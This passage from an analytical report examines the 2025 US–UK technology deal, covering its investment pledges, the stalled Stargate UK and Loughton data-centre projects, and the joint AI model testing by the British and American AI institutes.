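| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Expansion of its British business through 2030 |
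| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres |
| Scale AI | £39 million | Expansion of its European headquarters in London |

They add up to about £31.4 billion, which matches the headline figure of "more than £31 billion". Microsoft accounts for 70% of it. The government also listed OpenAI and Nvidia as investors but gave no sum for either, so Stargate UK apparently adds nothing to the total. The headline credits the money to American firms, although the release describes AI Pathfinder as British. Some of the spending had also begun before the deal. Google was opening a data centre in Hertfordshire, which it must have started building long before September 2025.

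Ministers later credited the deal with other sums, which are hard to reconcile because they count different things. On 21 November 2025 Narayan, the junior technology minister, told a House of Lords committee that companies had committed £24.25 billion "in this last month alone". His letter, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), and Kendall's statement to Parliament three days later both mentioned British and international companies, and neither connected the money with the US deal. But in its DeepMind press release of 11 December, the government said "the pact helped secure" the same £24.25 billion "in November alone".

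The period had changed along with the explanation, since a month ending on 21 November begins in October. The release also put the total at "over £816 millions a day, or £516,000 per minute", but the two rates are inconsistent. Spread over November, £24.25 billion is about £808 million a day and £561,000 a minute, so somebody may have swapped two digits in the per-minute figure. The government gave no full breakdown. Narayan and Kendall mentioned about £10 billion for data centres in south Wales, and Narayan listed £350 million from seven AI companies. Even if both are part of the total, more than half of it is unexplained. Microsoft is involved in the Welsh project, so its £22 billion may include some of the same money.

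The totals for the whole state visit are larger because they include more than the technology pledges. Lentini and Adam cited £150 billion of American investment in Britain, while Kaye, in *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*, reported £250 billion, which appears to include British investment in the US. The £300 billion that Kyle credited to the deal in June 2026 seems closest to that two-way figure because, in Martuscelli's account, he was describing "commercial activity across the Atlantic", which is broader than investment in Britain. Only the £31 billion comes with a list of amounts that can be added up. Even for those pledges, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026).

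### Stargate UK and Loughton

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for expanding its data centre capacity for training and running its models. For the British version, Nvidia would supply the chips and Nscale the data centres. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processors in the first quarter of 2026, perhaps rising to 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying a facility's output, so OpenAI was offering to consider becoming Nscale's customer. Its models could then run in Britain for users such as banks, public services and national security bodies, which may need their data to stay under British law. The main site was to be Cobalt Park, near Newcastle, in one of the "AI growth zones" where the government encourages data centres.

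On 9 April 2026, just after that first quarter ended, OpenAI paused the project. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI said the project would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The Next Web reported that industrial electricity costs roughly four times as much in Britain as in the United States, and that OpenAI was also concerned about unsettled rules on AI and copyright. Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's efforts to rein in its spending before a stock market listing. That seems at least as important, because British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project.

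By July 2026 nobody had applied for planning permission or begun construction at Cobalt Park. The Guardian had found that OpenAI apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. OpenAI has neither cancelled the project nor announced a restart. In October, Kirkwood described investment pledges linked to the deal as "abandoned".

Nscale's supercomputer project at Loughton in Essex, intended for Microsoft, is separate from Stargate UK, though accounts sometimes confuse the two. Nscale promised 23,040 graphics processors there by early 2027, but a Guardian reporter who visited in March 2026 found the site in use as a scaffolding yard. On 19 October Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out, according to an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Ingham's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*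 (2026) reports that Nscale says it remains committed to the site, but that grid power will not arrive until the 2030s. Microsoft may still spend its pledged £22 billion elsewhere in Britain, but the supercomputer was the only specific project the government mentioned when it described the pledge.

Nscale is going ahead with a smaller project with BT and Nvidia, of up to 14 megawatts across three BT sites. It has also invested €695 million in Portugal to supply a Microsoft campus with 66,000 newer Nvidia chips, more than the roughly 54,000 it would have installed at Loughton and in the largest version of Stargate UK combined.

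OpenAI did not blame the suspension of the memorandum, and lifting the suspension would not have helped much. The memorandum's AI section does not address electricity prices or grid connections, and new reactors under its nuclear section would arrive far too late. Lentini and Adam had warned in November 2025 that affordable energy would be critical to the deal's ambitions.

### Dependence on American suppliers

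Some critics argue that the deal makes Britain more dependent on American technology. The London defence think tank RUSI asked, in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, how "sovereign" infrastructure can be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it. It also worried that their chief executives' ties to Trump's movement exposed British infrastructure to political uncertainty. But it accepted that Britain had few good options, since it needs foreign capital and should not turn to China for it. A critic who described himself as "pro-US" told ITPro, in *It's a strikingly unequal partnership*, that the investment would not make Britain "a true player" and that data centres would strain local water supplies.

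Putting the servers in Britain only partly reduces dependence on the United States. British law applies to the data centres, and the data can stay in the country, but American law can require American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. The US government also controls exports of advanced chips. The dependence is commercial as well. Nscale is British, but its Stargate UK and Loughton projects each relied on one large American customer, and both are in doubt now that those customers have stepped back.

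In September 2025 the government said British businesses would get the advanced chips they needed to compete. Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, said British companies could be "makers, not takers" of the technology. By 2026 ministers were also funding domestic alternatives through the £1.1 billion hardware plan and Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that invests in AI companies in Britain. These sums matter to start-ups, but the hardware plan is a twentieth the size of Microsoft's pledge. Kendall said she wanted British chips "deployed alongside established vendors".

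Business groups mostly regard the closeness as an advantage. techUK argued that being "in lockstep with the US" gives British technology credibility and influence. The CBI called the announcements a "vote of confidence" but added that businesses would want to see delivery. The dependence predates the memorandum, and suspending the memorandum did not reduce it.

### The risk to British regulation

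Other critics fear that Britain will give up powers to regulate and tax technology companies. Before the governments published the text, Nick Dearden, director of the campaign group Global Justice Now, said, according to Common Dreams, "We don't know what we have given away." He thought American technology executives wanted Britain to weaken its regulation, drop the digital services tax and make mergers easier. The published memorandum contains none of these concessions and could not have enforced them, because it is not binding.

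The suspension made the fear more credible, because American officials tied the deal's future to their trade complaints. In October 2026, Kirkwood asked whether the government would now "trade away digital regulatory powers" for closer ties with Washington. If it did, it would probably do so through the Economic Prosperity Deal, because the memorandum depends on "substantive progress" towards formalizing and implementing that deal. A formal trade agreement could be binding, unlike either of the current texts.

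The US has previously used binding trade agreements to limit digital regulation. Under its 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada, a government generally cannot demand a company's source code as a condition of selling software, though regulators can still obtain it for a specific investigation. A similar clause could make it harder for Britain to require every AI developer to submit code before releasing a model. Neither the US nor the British government has published such a clause for an agreement between them.

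Ministers have said they will not bargain away digital regulation, and Burnham's offer on the digital services tax was limited. The tax raises around £800 million a year, according to ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. Kirkwood noted that Starmer's government almost cut the tax in exchange for lower tariffs, so the assurances carry some weight but are not guarantees. Lentini and Adam would welcome some of the changes that campaigners fear. They wanted the government to reconsider the tax's long-term role and saw an opportunity for a "more lenient" AI policy that still took account of risks.

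So far Britain has kept both its digital services tax and its online safety law, and the memorandum has not taken effect. This matters little for the four focus areas, since either country could do almost everything in them alone. American tariffs put more pressure on Britain to concede, and they would hurt British exporters with or without the memorandum.

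## AI standards and testing, and the earlier US–UK agreements

The eighth focus area concerns two organisations that were already testing AI models together when Trump and Starmer signed the memorandum. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is now in the Cabinet Office. In the text the White House published, their "shared mission" is "to promote secure AI innovation". Under the memorandum, they would work towards best practices in metrology and standards for AI models, learn more about what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

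### What a measurement standard would be

Metrology is the science of measurement. An object weighs the same on British and American scales because both countries calibrate them to the same definition of the kilogram. AI testing has no comparable shared standard. A model's test score depends on the exact version of the model, the wording of the instructions, the length of answer the tester allowed and the program that marked the answers. A measurement standard would specify these choices, or at least require testers to report them.

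In October and November 2024, for example, the two institutes and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the Americans measured 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%, a gap much too large to be chance, since the American figure had a margin of error of about half a point. When the teams compared code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and had extracted its final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

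On a second test, of reading comprehension, the Americans measured 82.7 and the British 73.3, on a scale that rewards both accuracy and completeness. Debugging could not resolve the difference. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions and had asked the model to reason before answering. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a determined user could get. The determined user matters more when testing for dangerous capabilities, so a standard would have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model.

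A measurement standard tells testers how to run and report a test. None of this work is regulation, since it does not prohibit companies from releasing models that score above a set limit, or fine them for doing so. Lawmakers who want to require safety tests still need somebody to define them. In April 2024 TIME noted that both the EU's AI Act and an executive order by Joe Biden, which Trump later revoked, required developers of powerful models to disclose test results. Such a rule achieves little if each company can choose test settings that make its model look harmless.

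### The April 2024 agreement and its results

Britain and the US set up their AI safety institutes a day apart in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By April 2024 Britain had committed £100 million to its institute and the US $10 million, according to TIME. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they were getting started.

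Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the institutes on 1 April 2024. The table compares its main provisions, taken from the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), with the 2025 text:

| Subject | April 2024 agreement | September 2025 memorandum | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Develop a shared approach, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Work towards best practices in metrology and standards | The teams compared methods on one open model but otherwise ran mostly separate tests |
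| Joint testing | At least one exercise on a publicly accessible model | Nothing specific | Done in autumn 2024, with Singapore |
| Research | Collaborate on technical safety research | Improve understanding of the most advanced models | Tests of two models before release |
| Staff | "Explore" exchanges | Exchange staff | Unclear |
| Information | Share it across all their activities, within the law and contracts | Nothing specific | The teams shared code and logs for the open model |
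| Other countries | Build similar partnerships and work on international testing standards | Nothing specific | An international network of institutes |

The Llama exercise met the commitment to a joint test, since anyone could download that model. The institutes learned more about testing than about Llama. The network admitted that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

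The institutes went beyond the agreement when they tested two models that the public could not yet use. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released that December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* report that the institutes looked at biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and gave the companies their findings before release. They called their work "separate but complementary tests". The cybersecurity results illustrate how separate they were. The figures in brackets are the best score by any of the older models used for comparison:

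| Model | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% (35%) | 36% (29%) |
| o1 | 45% (35%) | 36% (46%) |

The new Claude did slightly worse than the best older model on the American test but better on the British one. The reverse was true of o1. These results are compatible because the Americans used 40 public challenges, while the British figures cover only the "apprentice" level of a set of 47, most of them private. Claude's shortfall on the American test was also only one challenge. But a minister who saw only one institute's results would have drawn a different conclusion depending on which institute it was.

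The British comparison score is also odd. In November no model in the British results scored above 36%. In December the best comparison model scored 46%, although the four models compared with o1 were the same four that appeared in the November report. Either the institute changed its set-up or it did not run every model both times. Shared metrology would help with this sort of problem.

In the Claude test, both institutes also checked the safeguards meant to stop the model from answering harmful requests, and found that testers could often get round them. NIST described this as consistent with earlier research on other systems. Lentini and Adam list further similar joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic as part of the cooperation before the memorandum. Its purpose was to find weaknesses that the companies could then fix.

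The UK's AISI withheld its biology results for both models, so the only public findings in that field are from the American institute.

### What the 2025 text changes

The 2025 text is firmer on staff exchanges, which the institutes would carry out rather than merely "explore". The word "metrology" is new, but Donelan had already told Parliament, in a statement on the 2024 agreement, that the institutes would develop international standards for safety testing (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

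Most of the other changes make the commitments looser. The 2024 agreement included one output that outsiders could check, the joint test. The 2025 text has no such output, and it also leaves out information sharing and partnerships with other countries. "Working towards best practices" is a weaker commitment than developing a shared approach, because officials can work towards best practices indefinitely without establishing any.

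These omissions probably matter little in practice, since the memorandum leaves existing agreements unchanged. The 2024 agreement is also more secure, because it took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, whereas the 2025 memorandum cannot take effect until there is progress on trade. Lentini and Adam credit the 2025 deal with formalising the institutes' collaboration, but the 2024 agreement had already done that. The White House said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, though there is better evidence of refocusing than of strengthening.

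### From safety to security and innovation

Both institutes had "Safety" in their names when they signed the 2024 agreement but had dropped it by the time of the 2025 memorandum. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the British institute in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech".

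Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", which is consistent with dropping bias only if the institute had already been doing little about it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, implied this when he said it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed".

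The new name still allowed work on AI systems that escape human control. Ten days later, a minister warned in a statement of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025).

The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks, along with voluntary standards. It also directed CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", jobs that have little to do with testing.

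MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute continuing its core mission under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The evidence favours MacKenzie on testing, because the joint tests of 2024 already concentrated on subjects that fit the new names. Carvao seems right about the international role. AISI is supposed to agree standards with CAISI, which has instructions to dominate them, and British law may be among the foreign regulation that CAISI has to guard against.

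The memorandum's wording reflects the new priorities. The word "safety" does not appear under the AI heading, although the nuclear section promises "the highest standards of safety". The governments want to use metrology and evaluations "to enable adoption and advance our collective security". In 2024 Raimondo spoke of the "full spectrum of risks", to national security and society more broadly. Both descriptions would cover a test of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon, but only Raimondo's would cover a test for bias in hiring.

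The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### The declarations of 2020 and 2023

The two governments had also made broader promises about AI. In September 2020, during Trump's first term, they signed a declaration on cooperation in AI research and development. In June 2023 Biden and Rishi Sunak announced the Atlantic Declaration, which covered AI among several technologies. Here is the AI content of both beside the 2025 text:

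| | September 2020 | June 2023 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Joint research, contact between researchers and students, opposition to authoritarian uses | Safe and responsible development, data flows | Science, compute, space, policy, exports, infrastructure, skills, model testing |
| Bodies | The two governments | Mainly the two governments | Ten agencies and institutes, by name |
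| Dates | None | An AI safety summit in Britain later that year | None for the focus areas |
| Money | None | None specifically for AI | None, and an explicit statement that nothing commits either side to spend |
| Legal form | Political declaration | Political declaration | Non-binding memorandum, conditional on trade talks |

All of these agreements include joint research, but none provides money. The 2025 text is better than its predecessors at identifying who would do the work. But the 2023 declaration had one AI promise with a date, the summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park that November. The declaration also led to the Data Bridge for personal data. Results from the 2020 declaration are harder to trace, and Lentini and Adam start their history of AI cooperation in 2023. They thought the lack of legal force was a particular problem for the 2025 deal because of its "similarity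 to pledges made under previous Administrations".

The clearest addition in 2025 is the treatment of AI as a product for the two countries to export, whereas the earlier declarations treated it mainly as something to research and develop responsibly. The memorandum is also the first of these agreements to make cooperation on AI depend on a trade deal. The US and UK governments' *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) said the two countries would "explore ways to deepen our trade and investment relationship", but its other commitments did not depend on this.

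### Joint work during the suspension

The institutes were working together in July 2026, seven months after the US suspended the technology deal. On 23 July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with others on a test of turning a known software flaw into a complete attack.

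The most likely explanation is the 2024 agreement, which gave the institutes a basis for joint work that did not depend on the trade talks. The choice of model may also have helped. CAISI's tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems, and testing a Chinese model raises no question about sharing an American company's secrets.

It is less clear what the institutes did together in the first months of the suspension. A member of the House of Lords asked about the suspension's effect on AI collaboration. In a reply of 2 January 2026, recorded by the UK Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to recent progress in quantum research and fusion but did not mention the institutes.

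AISI had more difficulty getting access to American models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

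A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In 2024, however, both institutes tested Claude and o1 before release. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. There is some logic in this, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, but the companies released these models to the public anyway. AISI apparently lost the chance to report problems in time for the companies to fix them before launch.

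On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The episode shows AISI's position better than the wording of the eighth focus area does. American companies build most of the leading models, share them with AISI voluntarily, and may stop if the US government asks. The memorandum would not have helped even if it had been in effect, because it states an intention to improve the two governments' "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" but does not promise either of them access to any model. While in opposition, Kyle had said that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their safety test results, but this would not necessarily have given AISI models to test.

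### The defence partnership of September 2026

On the day of those launches, the British government announced a separate defence AI partnership with the US. The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office are to develop AI and autonomous systems that both countries' forces can use together, partly to protect infrastructure such as sea lanes and airspace (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, 2026). The British government linked the partnership to AUKUS, its security pact with Australia and the US, rather than to the Technology Prosperity Deal.

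The announcement is no more concrete than most of the memorandum's AI provisions. It names two bodies and states a purpose, but Business Quarter noted that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects. The two militaries will need to agree on how to test the systems they share. CAISI and AISI could help, since CAISI's tasks include developing evaluation methods with the Pentagon and AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. But the announcement gives neither of them a role.
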